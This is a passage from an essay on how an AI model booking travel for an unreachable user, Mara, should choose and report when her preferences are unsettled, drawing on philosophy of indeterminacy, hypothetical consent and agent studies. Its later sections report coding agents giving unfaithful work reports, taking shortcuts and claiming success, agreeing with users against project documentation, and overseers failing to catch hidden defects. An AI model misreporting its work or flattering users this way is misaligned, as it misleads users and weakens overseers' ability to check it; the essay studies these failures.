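Caprice forbids the ticket only because we have allowed Mara just two completions. Two is the right number in Williams's Cabinet, where Alpha either is Omega or isn't, and Williams sees no reason to add mixtures of those completions.

Choices between values are different. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, discusses a person with a bag of goods to give away, who can turn left to an arts charity or right to a homeless charity. If the arts give an option a value of $x$ and the relief of suffering gives it a value of $y$, its overall value is

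$$A x + (1-A) y,$$

where $A$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Williams thinks that 0 and 1 are definitely wrong, because both values matter, and that the correct weight lies in some zone. Nothing settles where in the zone it lies. Every weight in the zone then gives one completion.

We can treat Mara in the same way. Let $w$ be the weight on rest and family. The ticket is best when $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, the same limits as for the probability $p$ on the hidden-fact reading. But $w$ measures how much rest and family count, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that anything is 60% likely.

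Which set of completions is right depends on what is unsettled. Suppose Mara once told her sister, after some wine, that she'd visit if the conference ever fell through. It may be unsettled whether that was a promise, but the only candidates are that it was and that it wasn't. The choice between home and a holiday has more candidates, because Mara might, on hearing the news, feel pulled both ways and want to keep both plans open. Nothing about her rules that out, so it is an admissible completion, and one in which she would want the ticket. A designer who leaves it off the list has to explain why she could only strongly favor one plan or the other. The case for a range of weights is therefore better here, and so is the case for the ticket.

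The designer still has to say how wide the range is. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the ticket is best at every weight in the range and Caprice requires it. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, Caprice permits all three options. With the weights spread evenly over that wider range, Randomize would have the assistant buy the ticket two thirds of the time, the flight one sixth of the time, and the holiday one sixth of the time.

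### Options that nobody should take

Caprice also needs amending, whichever set we use. Suppose the airline sells the flight home in two versions at the same price, one with a voucher for a trip back to the coast. If Mara would want to go home, the voucher is worthless to her and both versions score 10. If she would want to stay, the holiday scores 10, the flight with the voucher 2 and the plain flight 0. Caprice permits the plain flight because it ties for best on the "home" completion. But no sensible assistant would buy it, since the flight with the voucher is as good on that completion and better on the other.

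Under another rule, there is no fact about whether the assistant should take an option that is best on some completions but not on others. This rule is no better, because the plain flight is clearly the wrong purchase. The obvious fix is to exclude dominated options, where some alternative is at least as good on every completion and better on at least one.

A designer can keep Caprice and add the ban, but that still rules out the ticket if there are two completions. Or they can stop requiring that an option be best on at least one completion, and permit everything that isn't dominated. That allows the ticket, but also terrible hedges, such as doing nothing when the flight scores 10 and 4.9.

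Or they can add up each option's scores over all the completions. On Mara's two completions, the ticket gets 14 and the other three options get 10 each. This rule never picks a dominated option and never gives up a lot on one completion to gain very little on another, but it treats every completion as equally likely to be true. The result therefore depends on how the designer draws up the list, as the share of completions did earlier. If they split "stay" into three completions that the holiday suits equally well, the holiday gets 30 points and the ticket 28.

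The table shows what each rule permits for Mara's original four options.

| Rule | Two completions | Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Weights from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on some completion and not dominated | Flight or holiday | Ticket | Flight, holiday or ticket |
| Best in the worst case | Ticket | Ticket | Ticket |
| Anything not dominated | Flight, holiday or ticket | Ticket | Flight, holiday or ticket |
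| Highest total, counting completions equally | Ticket | Ticket | Ticket |

None of the rules permits doing nothing, because buying the ticket is better on every completion. Even an assistant that acts only when acting is better on every completion would buy it.

### What the facts running out amounts to

The choice between these rules depends partly on what we think indeterminacy is. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys the options with the example of a man who said something to Mary at a party that may or may not have been a promise to vote for her. He remembers his exact words and how drunk he was, but these facts don't settle whether he promised. Williams sorts the possible answers to whether he should vote for her into three families and picks the strongest member of each.

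One family of views treats indeterminacy as a source of ordinary uncertainty. The man would be unsure whether he promised, as Mara's assistant is unsure whether she would want to go home, and both would choose by expected value. But someone who knows that there is no fact has no reason to look for evidence or hope for one answer, as someone ordinarily uncertain does. Expected value also can permit both the flight and the holiday only if they tie, which happens at 50%. The £30 refund then breaks the tie and makes the flight compulsory, though someone torn between the two would still be torn. This second objection matters little to Mara's assistant tonight, because the ticket beats both plans with or without the refund, but it would matter if the tickets had sold out.

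The best-known view in this family is epistemicism, which holds that vague words have exact but unknowable cut-offs. Williams objects that the usual explanation of why we can't know them doesn't suit moral words. That explanation relies on the cut-offs shifting whenever people use a word slightly differently, but two societies that disagreed widely about what is permissible would still seem to be arguing about the same thing. He prefers the view of the philosophers Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron that it can be unsettled today whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that we can still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. This view fits Mara's decision on landing very well. It less clearly fits what she would have wanted during the flight, since no later event will settle that.

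A second family of theories revises logic. On some of them, an unsettled claim is neither true nor false. On others, it is both, or it is true to some degree. Williams uses a bird that likes blue things to show how much can depend on the choice of theory. The bird can peck right and make one more blue object, or peck left and make two objects that are borderline blue. Suppose it counts the objects for which "this is blue" is *true*. Pecking right always adds 1. Pecking left adds 0 if borderline claims are neither true nor false, and 2 if they are both. If the objects are blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2, and at degree 0.4 it adds 0.8.

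The same applies to how a designer states an assistant's goal. "Satisfy Mara's wishes" and "satisfy the wishes it is true that Mara has" can differ, though they sound identical. If there are truth-value gaps, neither the flight nor the holiday earns credit under the second goal, so the assistant can choose between them only by her settled wishes, such as not wasting money.

Williams thinks the best theory in this family uses degrees of truth. The chooser takes the option that is permissible to the highest degree, so with two completions the flight and the holiday tie at 0.5 and the changeable ticket gets 0. He notes that the matching rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do what is most probably right, fails in cases like that of the doctor with three drugs. Our original question is close to asking whether the rule for indeterminacy fails too, because the changeable ticket corresponds to the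 drug that partly works.

In the third family, which Williams favours when logic stays classical, the chooser makes a judgement. The man decides that his words were a promise, votes for Mary, and treats similar words as promises from then on. His decision is arbitrary, but nobody can criticise it from a neutral position. Williams adds that the man will still have good reason to feel uneasy, because the process that led him to his judgement could as easily have led him to the opposite one, which makes it unreliable by his own standards. A decent person avoids such decisions when a clearly permissible option is available. Mara's assistant has such an option if we accept that every admissible weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

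### Two sealed envelopes

So far the assistant has known which booking it was making. The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case in which the chooser doesn't know which option they are taking, and we can adapt it to Mara. Suppose she is awake and so torn between the flight home and the holiday that a £30 refund on either wouldn't settle it. A travel agent has tossed a fair coin to decide which plan's voucher goes in the left envelope and which goes in the right. The left envelope also has £30 clipped to it. The assistant must take one envelope without opening it.

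It seems obvious that the assistant should take the left envelope, since each envelope is equally likely to hold either plan and the left one also contains £30. But there is a surprisingly good argument that it may take either. If the left envelope holds the flight, the choice is between the flight with £30 and the holiday, and Mara has no preference. If it holds the holiday, the choice is between the holiday with £30 and the flight, and she again has no preference. Either way, Mara wouldn't prefer the left envelope if she could see the contents, so it is unclear why the assistant has to prefer it while they are hidden.

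Hare favours taking the money. To see why, we can fix a completion and then average over the coin. On the "home" completion, with the £30 worth 0.2 points, the left envelope is worth 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 5.2 and the right one 5. The "stay" completion gives the same figures, so the left envelope is better on every completion. Once somebody had opened the envelopes, neither would be better on every completion. Likewise, if Mara's assistant faced this choice a hundred times and always took the left envelope, she could expect the same mixture of flights and holidays as from the right envelope and would have £3,000 more.

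This undermines a natural test for anyone who chooses on another's behalf. An assistant might ask of each option, "Would Mara prefer this if she knew everything I could find out?" For the left envelope the answer is no, even before anyone opens it. An assistant that acted only on the preferences Mara would have if fully informed could pass up money she could have had whenever it chose between sealed prospects. It does better to compare the prospects as they stand when it has to choose, on each way of filling in her wishes.

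### Choices that depend on each other

Suppose the changeable tickets have sold out. On Monday the assistant must either cancel Mara's hotel for a refund worth 2 points or keep the room, and on Tuesday it must either book her flight home or let her stay. The best plan is to cancel and fly if she would want to go home, and to keep the room and use it if she would want to stay. Cancelling on Monday and staying on Tuesday is bad on both completions, because Mara gets the same holiday but pays 2 points more for a late room. Keeping the room and flying home is also bad on both, because she pays for a room she doesn't use.

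An assistant that applied Caprice separately each day could end up with either of these combinations, since each day's action is best on some completion. If it picked at random each day, it would end up with one of them half the time.

Williams's remedy is to let earlier choices constrain later ones. The chooser starts with a list of all the completions and, after each action, crosses out those on which that action wasn't best. After cancelling the hotel, the assistant crosses out "stay", so on Tuesday it has to book the flight. He also shows that if the chooser picks at random each time from the remaining completions, each whole plan is as likely as it would be if the chooser had drawn one completion at the start and followed it throughout.

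Adam Elga, another philosopher, found a problem with this. Suppose a travel site offers Mara a £30 credit if the assistant waits until midnight before choosing, and prices won't change in the meantime. Waiting is plainly a good idea. But an assistant that knows it will pick at random at midnight must value waiting at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 = 5.2 on each completion. On either completion, some booking made now is worth 10, so waiting is best on neither and the rule forbids it.

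Williams considers several ways out. The simplest is to let the assistant choose a plan, so that its options include "wait, then book the flight" and "wait, then book the holiday". The first scores 10.2 on the "home" completion and the second scores 10.2 on the "stay" completion, and every completion favours waiting. He doubts that ordinary people can plan for every contingency, so he offers a version in which each completion comes with a complete plan and the chooser only has to follow at least one of the remaining plans. An assistant should find this easier than people do, because it can store a few dozen bookings in a file.

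The remedy leaves open how long a pick should bind. Williams says the crossed-out list may be mere bookkeeping that keeps the chooser's actions consistent, or it may mean the chooser has formed a belief. Bookkeeping is much safer when the choice is somebody else's. Suppose the admissible weights on going home run evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and the assistant picks the flight. That crosses out every weight below 0.5. Next year another event falls through, but this time seats are expensive, so the flight home is worth only 8 even if Mara wants it. The flight then beats the holiday only for weights above about 0.56, which make up 41% of the original range but 81% of what remains. One arbitrary pick has roughly doubled the chance that she goes home a year later, although nothing about Mara has changed.

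A sensible limit is for earlier picks to bind later ones only as long as inconsistency could leave Mara worse off on every completion. The hotel and flight picks should bind each other, and so should the picks in a chain of swaps that Ruth Chang describes. Suppose the assistant gives up a flight with a £30 refund for the holiday, then gives up the holiday for the same flight without the refund. Each swap is permissible by itself, but together they leave Mara £30 poorer for nothing. Flying home from one conference and staying on after the next doesn't leave her worse off in this way, so the list of binding picks should start afresh.

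Sarah Moss responds differently to puzzles like Elga's. She compares people with imprecise beliefs, who are open to several exact probabilities at once, to people in moral dilemmas. On her account, what someone should do depends on which of these precise views they identify with when they act, and they may change their mind. This seems right for Mara. If she cancels her hotel on Monday because she has decided to go home, and on Tuesday realises she would rather see the coast, she has lost some money but needn't have been irrational on either day. We would think it odd to tell her she must now go home because she cancelled a hotel.

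But the assistant probably can't use the same excuse. When Mara changes her mind, she replaces one view of what she wants with another. The assistant held no view of its own about her week. If it cancels on Monday and stays on Tuesday without learning anything new, it has only made a second arbitrary pick, and Mara bears the consequences. So Williams's rule suits the assistant and Moss's suits the principal. When Mara lands and overrules the assistant, earlier picks shouldn't bind her.

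### An assistant that is unsure which reading holds

After the checks, the assistant put the chance that Mara has a wish at between 20% and 50%. It can average over her possible wishes if she has one, and use a rule for indeterminacy if she doesn't. To combine the two methods, it still needs to know how much a flight home is worth if she has no wish either way.

In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross argue that the dominant views about choosing when we are unsure how to value our options can't be applied to someone who gives some credence to an indeterminate theory. They also argue that those views are too demanding and leave no room for doing more than duty requires. On their own view, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preferences. Horton has put this roughly as the requirement that someone with permissible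 preferences could rationally choose the option. We therefore don't need to settle on a single value where one is missing. We can calculate expected utility under each permissible set of preferences and permit any option that comes out best under at least one of them.

Horton and Ross write about a person making their own choices. For an assistant, it makes sense to replace permissible preferences with the preferences Mara could have, given everything true of her. The table applies this to her case with only two completions, and keeps the assumption that if she has a wish, there is a 60% chance it is to go home.

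| Chance that Mara has a wish | Best option if we fill the gap with "home" | Best option if we fill the gap with "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Ticket (7, against 6.8 for the flight) | Ticket (7, against 5.2 for the holiday) |
| 60% | Flight (7.6) | Ticket (7, against 6.4 for the holiday) |
| 20% | Flight (9.2) | Holiday (8.8) |

The ticket is compulsory above 75%, optional between 50% and 75%, and forbidden below 50%. The assistant's estimate is between 20% and 50%, so the ticket would be forbidden, although that estimate is partly a guess.

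Using a range of weights largely removes the difficulty. If we fill the gap with any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the ticket is best or tied for best at every possible chance that Mara has a wish. When the ticket is best on every admissible weighting and on the hidden-fact average, the assistant can buy it without knowing which reading is true. Designers should therefore focus on finding options like the ticket and deciding how torn Mara could plausibly be, since estimating the chance that she has a wish would help much less.

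### Settling the choice or only picking

Sometimes there is no changeable ticket, and the assistant has to pick between the flight and the holiday. Wang argues that AI agents face a further limitation here, which he calls the resolution problem. Even if an assistant could recognise that the plans are incomparable, he thinks it could only pick one arbitrarily. Sartre's student, by contrast, might decide that he is, above all, his mother's son, and so change what he is aiming at. The choice is then no longer hard for him, and the new aim guides what he does afterwards. Wang holds that AI agents lack the autonomy to modify their own objectives in this way, and he examines what we would gain and lose by granting it.

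Technically, this is hardly a barrier. A programmer could easily let an assistant raise the weight on rest and family from 0.5 to 0.6 after booking a flight home, and Williams's crossed-out completions have almost the same effect. Wang would probably say that this resolves nothing, because the system has no stake in the result and no reason for the change except the pick it just made. That is a real gap for an assistant acting on its own behalf, but Mara's assistant acts on her behalf, and the objectives at issue are hers. If it decided that she is someone who puts family first, it would be making for her, without asking, the kind of decision the student made for himself. It should pick, keep the linked bookings consistent, tell her that it picked, and leave its weights unchanged.

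Leaving the question open is harder when an assistant acts for a long time without supervision. For example, it might manage the savings of someone who can no longer express a view, and have to choose repeatedly between a safer income now and more for the grandchildren later. Switching back and forth incurs fees however the person's preferences are filled in, so earlier picks have to constrain later ones. After ten years of consistent picks, few ways of filling in those preferences may be left, and the assistant will have settled how the two aims compare without ever deciding to. The designer could limit this by having a relative make the first few picks, since those rule out the most possibilities.

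## Telling the principal who made the choice

When Mara lands, she'll learn that her assistant has changed her plans without her. It might write "I judged that you would want to go home", "I could not tell, so I chose what was safest" or "I do not think you had a settled view, so I chose". The table shows how true each report is on each of the two readings.

| Report to Mara | If she had a wish the assistant didn't know | If nothing settled what she would have wanted |
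|---|---|---|
| "I judged that you would want to go home" | True if the assistant's estimate was high; at 60% it makes a guess sound like knowledge | Misleading, because she had no wish to judge |
| "I could not tell, so I chose what was safest" | True of the changeable ticket | Right about the ticket, but implies that there was something to tell |
| "I do not think you had a settled view, so I chose" | Wrong about Mara | True |

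An assistant can tell Mara "I judged that you would want to go home" in good faith even if she had no wish either way, because it did make a forecast and may have believed it. But the message would mislead her. She would assume that something about her pointed towards home and that, if she'd rather stay, the assistant had misread her, when in fact there was nothing to misread and she would be deciding for the first time. She might also accept the assistant's account of her and never consider the holiday.

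"I do not think you had a settled view" has the opposite fault. If Mara reads the news and thinks "home, obviously", she'll find it odd to be told she had no view. After its checks, the assistant estimates a 20% to 50% chance that she had a wish, so the evidence doesn't support either claim. It can instead write a message that is true whether or not she had one: "I found nothing that settled whether you'd want to go home or stay, and you may not have had a view, so I bought a ticket you can change."

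### What a hypothetical wish can justify

Telling Mara "I judged that you would want to go home" also defends the choice on the grounds that she would have agreed. Philosophers disagree about how much hypothetical agreement can justify.

In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that hypothetical agreement justifies very little. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people who didn't know their own talents and tastes would agree to them. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He might well have agreed before the game to throw in any hand played with a short deck, but this shows only that the rule is fair, and its fairness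 is the real argument. Similarly, if someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify it, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin reasons that the man's will already leaned towards the transfusion, so he lost nothing when the doctor didn't consult him. Mara's assistant can claim the same exception on the hidden-fact reading, but not on the no-fact reading, because there her will leaned neither way and, by not being there to answer, she lost the chance to make the decision herself.

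Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a larger role. He first answers the objection that it adds no justification of its own. An unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, and her wanting to live already seems to justify the transfusion. Enoch replies with a comparison to chemistry. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves. Likewise, the patient might agree out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needs to know only that she would agree. Mara's assistant could then book the flight without knowing whether she'd want it because of her family or because she'd like to sleep in her own bed.

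Enoch's main argument compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. He may see his fear as something to overcome, but she identifies with her religious commitment, and going against it would be a kind of assault on who she is. Enoch calls this concern non-alienation and thinks hypothetical consent can address it.

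He distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the last say over one's own affairs. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments. But it's his dinner, and once he insists, she can't justify refusing by saying he would have agreed under other conditions, because hypothetical consent doesn't answer a concern about sovereignty.

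Both concerns apply to Mara. If her son's final is on Saturday, "I knew you'd want to be there" is a good justification for flying her home. How she spends a free Thursday is more like the salt. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters less, or differently, while a patient is unconscious, and the same seems true of a passenger nobody can reach. Sovereignty matters again as soon as Mara turns on her phone, so the report has to let her reverse the choice.

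Enoch's defence works only if Mara's commitments favour one plan. If they don't bear on the free week, neither the flight home nor the holiday goes against them, so her hypothetical consent counts neither for nor against the booking. If they conflict, each plan goes against something she cares about. In either case, the assistant has to justify its choice by something that actually happened. It can, because Mara gave it access to her bookings and presumably expected it to cope with surprises. By saying "I chose", the assistant appeals only to that authority. The wording also helps the designer remember that the authority has limits, since permission to rebook flights doesn't cover giving £500 to charity.

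Sometimes the hypothetical question has two answers. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as committed as any other but would give in and ask for the transfusion if she were awake. Her commitments count against treating her and her hypothetical consent counts in favour, and Enoch isn't sure which should prevail. Similarly, Mara may have resolved to spend more time at home but still choose the coast if woken. If the assistant tells her only "You would have wanted to go home", she won't know whether it went by her resolution or by what it thought she would choose.

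Cynthia Stark defended a more limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000). As Enoch reads her, what I would have agreed to can give me reasons without directly allowing others to act on me. On that view, Mara might have good reason not to complain about the flight even though her hypothetical wish did not give the assistant permission to book it.

### A report she can act on

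A useful message to Mara might read: "The conference is off. You could fly home tonight or keep the hotel until Sunday. I found nothing that showed which you'd want, and you may not have had a view, so I bought a changeable ticket for £240 instead of the £180 fixed fare. If you reply 'home' or 'stay' by 6 p.m., I'll arrange it at no extra charge. I won't treat my choice as your preference next time."

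The message includes both plans, as a fair question would. It explains why the assistant chose as it did and what the choice costs, so she can object to the extra £60 even if she likes the flight. It asks for a reply either way because, if the assistant treated silence as agreement, it couldn't tell whether she had made a decision or just hadn't read the message.

The last sentence concerns the assistant's own records. If the file says "prefers changeable tickets", the assistant will treat its own choice as evidence of Mara's preferences the next time an event falls through. The entry should instead say that the assistant made the choice while she was out of reach. If she replies "home", the entry should add that she chose home this time, because she may have decided only about this week.

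### What her approval shows

Suppose the changeable tickets had sold out, the assistant booked the flight home, and Mara replied "Great, thanks" to its message. Her reply is ratification, a principal's approval after the fact of a choice the assistant made for them. In agency law, ratification can bind a principal to a deal the agent had no authority to make, but generally only if the principal knew the important facts. One reason for the assistant to give a full report is that Mara can't properly approve the flight if she doesn't know she could have stayed.

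Her approval allows the assistant to stop looking for alternatives, but it is weak evidence that the choice was right. Suppose she had a wish, there was a 60% chance that it was to go home, and half of those who would rather have stayed accept a flight that is already booked. Then 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80% of people in her position approve of the flight, but only three quarters of those wanted to go home. If the assistant had booked the holiday instead, and half of those who wanted to go home had accepted it, 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% would have approved, so most people approve whichever option the assistant books.

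The error carries over to the next cancellation. An assistant that correctly allows for people going along with its booking raises its estimate from 60% to 75% after one "Great, thanks". That is above its 70% threshold, so it stops buying changeable tickets and books the flight outright. If three quarters of the people who would rather stay go along with the booking, the estimate rises only to 67%, and the assistant keeps buying changeable tickets. The designer would need to measure that share before letting approvals count as precedents.

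Later approval doesn't settle whether the choice was justified when the assistant made it, either. Enoch rejects explaining his patient cases by how the patients feel afterwards, because even a Christian Scientist who turned out to be perfectly happy with her transfusion would differ from the man who was afraid of needles. In Dworkin's case, the patient's later condemnation doesn't make the doctor's decision wrong.

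Experiments give good reason to expect people to accept a choice they are told was theirs. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes work by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes showed them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People usually didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* connects this result with findings that people come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less. If an assistant tells Mara that she would have wanted to go home, she can probably come up with the reasons herself.

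Defaults have a similar influence. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% of those who had to opt out and 79% of those who chose without a default. Whichever booking Mara finds is likewise her default.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* recounts an experiment by Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan in which people believed they were choosing between options that flashed by too quickly to see, but the options were dummies. They then rated the option they had supposedly chosen more highly. Their ratings didn't rise when they believed a computer had made the choice. So telling Mara "I chose" may affect her own preferences less than "I judged that you would want this", which presents the choice as hers. But an assistant acting for Mara isn't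 much like a computer in a laboratory, and the people in the experiment hadn't paid for a flight.

The older experiments on choice and liking have a flaw. People rated some objects, chose between two they had rated alike, and then rated them again. The ratings moved apart, and psychologists concluded that choosing had changed people's preferences. But someone who gives two objects the same score may already slightly prefer one, choose it for that reason, and report the preference more accurately the second time. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, explains that blind choices avoid this problem because they can't reflect an existing preference, though it finds other shortcomings in one study that used them with children and monkeys. The evidence that choices create preferences is real but weaker than the number of experiments suggests.

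An assistant can also make the record inaccurate by agreeing with its principal. Suppose Mara writes, "You knew I'd want to come home, didn't you?" The assistant didn't know, and it should say so. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how coding agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Each agent gave six replies. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did.

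### How often agents disclose a gap

All of this assumes the assistant notices that something is missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how often that happens with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long, cited reports. They first collected questions from three junior researchers over two weeks and compared the first version of each question with the version that finally got a good answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained something the first left out, such as the scope of the question (45% of those pairs), a technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

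They then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR and GPT-5.4 answered both versions. The first two are fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 used the same tools as DR Tulu. Another model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness of the gap. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 192. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for questions with every removable kind of detail taken out.

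| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

All three agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench, so the kind of question matters as well as the agent. When only the user's preferences were missing, the gap most like Mara's, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR never asked and GPT-5.4 asked at most 2.1% of the time. Users might learn of even fewer assumptions than the table suggests, because the classification drew on the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final answers.

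Wen and colleagues scored every answer against what the complete question had asked for. Removing all the details cut the scores by 26% to 65%, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. In one case, the complete question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, the answer drifted to patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. The reader would have seen a well-sourced report on the wrong subject. But an agent given a question about eczema without the words "moderate-to-severe" covered severe cases anyway and kept its full score.

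In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, and that the gaps they miss are often easy to fill correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that disclosure makes answers worse, only that it doesn't restore the lost quality. Each question was also made by removing details from a complete version, so there was always a fact to recover. The study therefore can't show whether an agent would ever write "I do not think you had a settled view".

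### Whether the reader can use what the agent discloses

Coding agents have the same problem, because users often read the agent's summary instead of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. One agent assured its user that a repair would create missing database tables in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Blatant false reports seem rarer in recent tests. In the low-cost assays, Codex and Gemini CLI each took a shortcut and reported the job as done twice in 12 runs, and most configurations never did.

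Omissions are much more common. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks. A model answered 92.7% of them correctly when it read the full record and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports to the user. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so they could have told the user almost everything, but the user would have had to know what to ask.

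More than half of the information missing from the reports concerned events they had mentioned in too little detail. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of an event to a report, the reader's accuracy didn't measurably change. Adding specific evidence from the record raised accuracy by 19 points more than the mention did, although some of that evidence shared words with the expected answers. Mara would similarly gain little from "I made some assumptions about your week", but she could check "I assumed you must be back by Saturday, because your calendar has a match at 2 p.m."

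Another program could look for choices the assistant didn't disclose. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, cut each session off before the objection, and tested whether a model could identify the decision. The best of eight models scored about 0.52 out of 1, so designers can't yet rely on a checker to find undisclosed choices.

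People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they can see its assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a display they built that listed a web agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were right, using this display for some tasks and a plain log for others. They took 230 seconds to correctly spot a wrong answer with the display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the display and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the display and 3.6 with the log. One participant reasoned that the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, so the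 answer must be right.

Some of the participants disagreed with the assumptions and would have changed them, which a report should allow. But a reasonable list of assumptions can also reassure a reader about a mistake that isn't on it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success in finding defects did. Many people already doubt agents but lack an easy way to check them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 62.6% of the software practitioners surveyed doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed.

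### Which choices to report

The assistant shouldn't report every choice it makes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that assessing each of an agent's decisions involves following its plan, remembering what it has already done and anticipating side effects, and that current interfaces don't support this. Suppose that reading one line takes away 0.1 points on the scale of Mara's table, and that her assistant makes forty small choices on a trip. Reading a line about each would take away 4 points, more than the 3 she loses by having the changeable ticket instead of her favourite plan.

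A designer can start by multiplying the chance that Mara will change something by what she gains if she does, then comparing the result with the burden of reading another line. There is a 40% chance that she will want to swap the fixed flight home for the holiday, and she would then gain 7 points, so a line about it is worth up to 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and belongs in the report. There is a 3% chance that she would rather have the window than the aisle seat. If that change is worth 1 point to her, the line is worth 0.03 and should stay in the log. The calculation works on both readings because it needs only a forecast of what she will do when she sees the report.

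But the calculation gives an absurd result for choices that she can't undo. If she can't change the outcome, it gives no value to a line telling her about the choice, so the worst mistakes would go unreported. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that had to share some notes with a person whom the user apparently didn't know well. The instruction didn't specify a level of access, and the agent left it at "Full Access". The user could change the setting later, but the other person might already have read the notes. The assistant should therefore report every irreversible choice, regardless of the calculation, and preferably ask before making it.

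The assistant should also report any choice it will use as a precedent. Mara doesn't need to hear about one aisle seat, but she should get one line if the assistant intends to book the aisle from now on, because any small loss would then recur on every flight. Everything else can go into a log she can ask about, with a line in the report such as "I also picked seats and meal times". Xu and colleagues found that a bare mention didn't help a reader answer questions. However, their reader couldn't ask the agent anything, whereas Mara can use the line to decide what to ask about.

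## Training data and tests that allow for no answer

Mara's assistant should tell her when it found no settled view, but the agents in these studies seldom mentioned any gap. Developers could try to train agents to report gaps and test whether they do. The usual methods work against this because they are designed as if the principal always had a wish for the agent to find.

### Data from forced choices

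Developers commonly train a language model on comparisons. The model writes two replies, a person called an annotator picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts such picks. They then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the assumption behind the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model. A single reward function $r^*$ exists, and the probability that people prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ after prompt $x$ is

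$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose someone asked Mara to choose a hundred times, required an answer each time, and she chose home 60 times. The formula then gives the flight home a reward lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Like her past bookings, this figure can't show whether she prefers home or is torn. An assistant that maximises the reward will send her home every time, however small the lead.

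The review lists known violations of the assumption. People's preferences can be circular, and annotators can differ from one another, in which case pairwise comparisons can't reveal which types of annotator there are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* addresses a different case, in which one person has no preference between two replies. It calls the current procedure "flawed from the start" because annotators generally can't answer that two replies are incomparable.

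### Simulated users with one right answer

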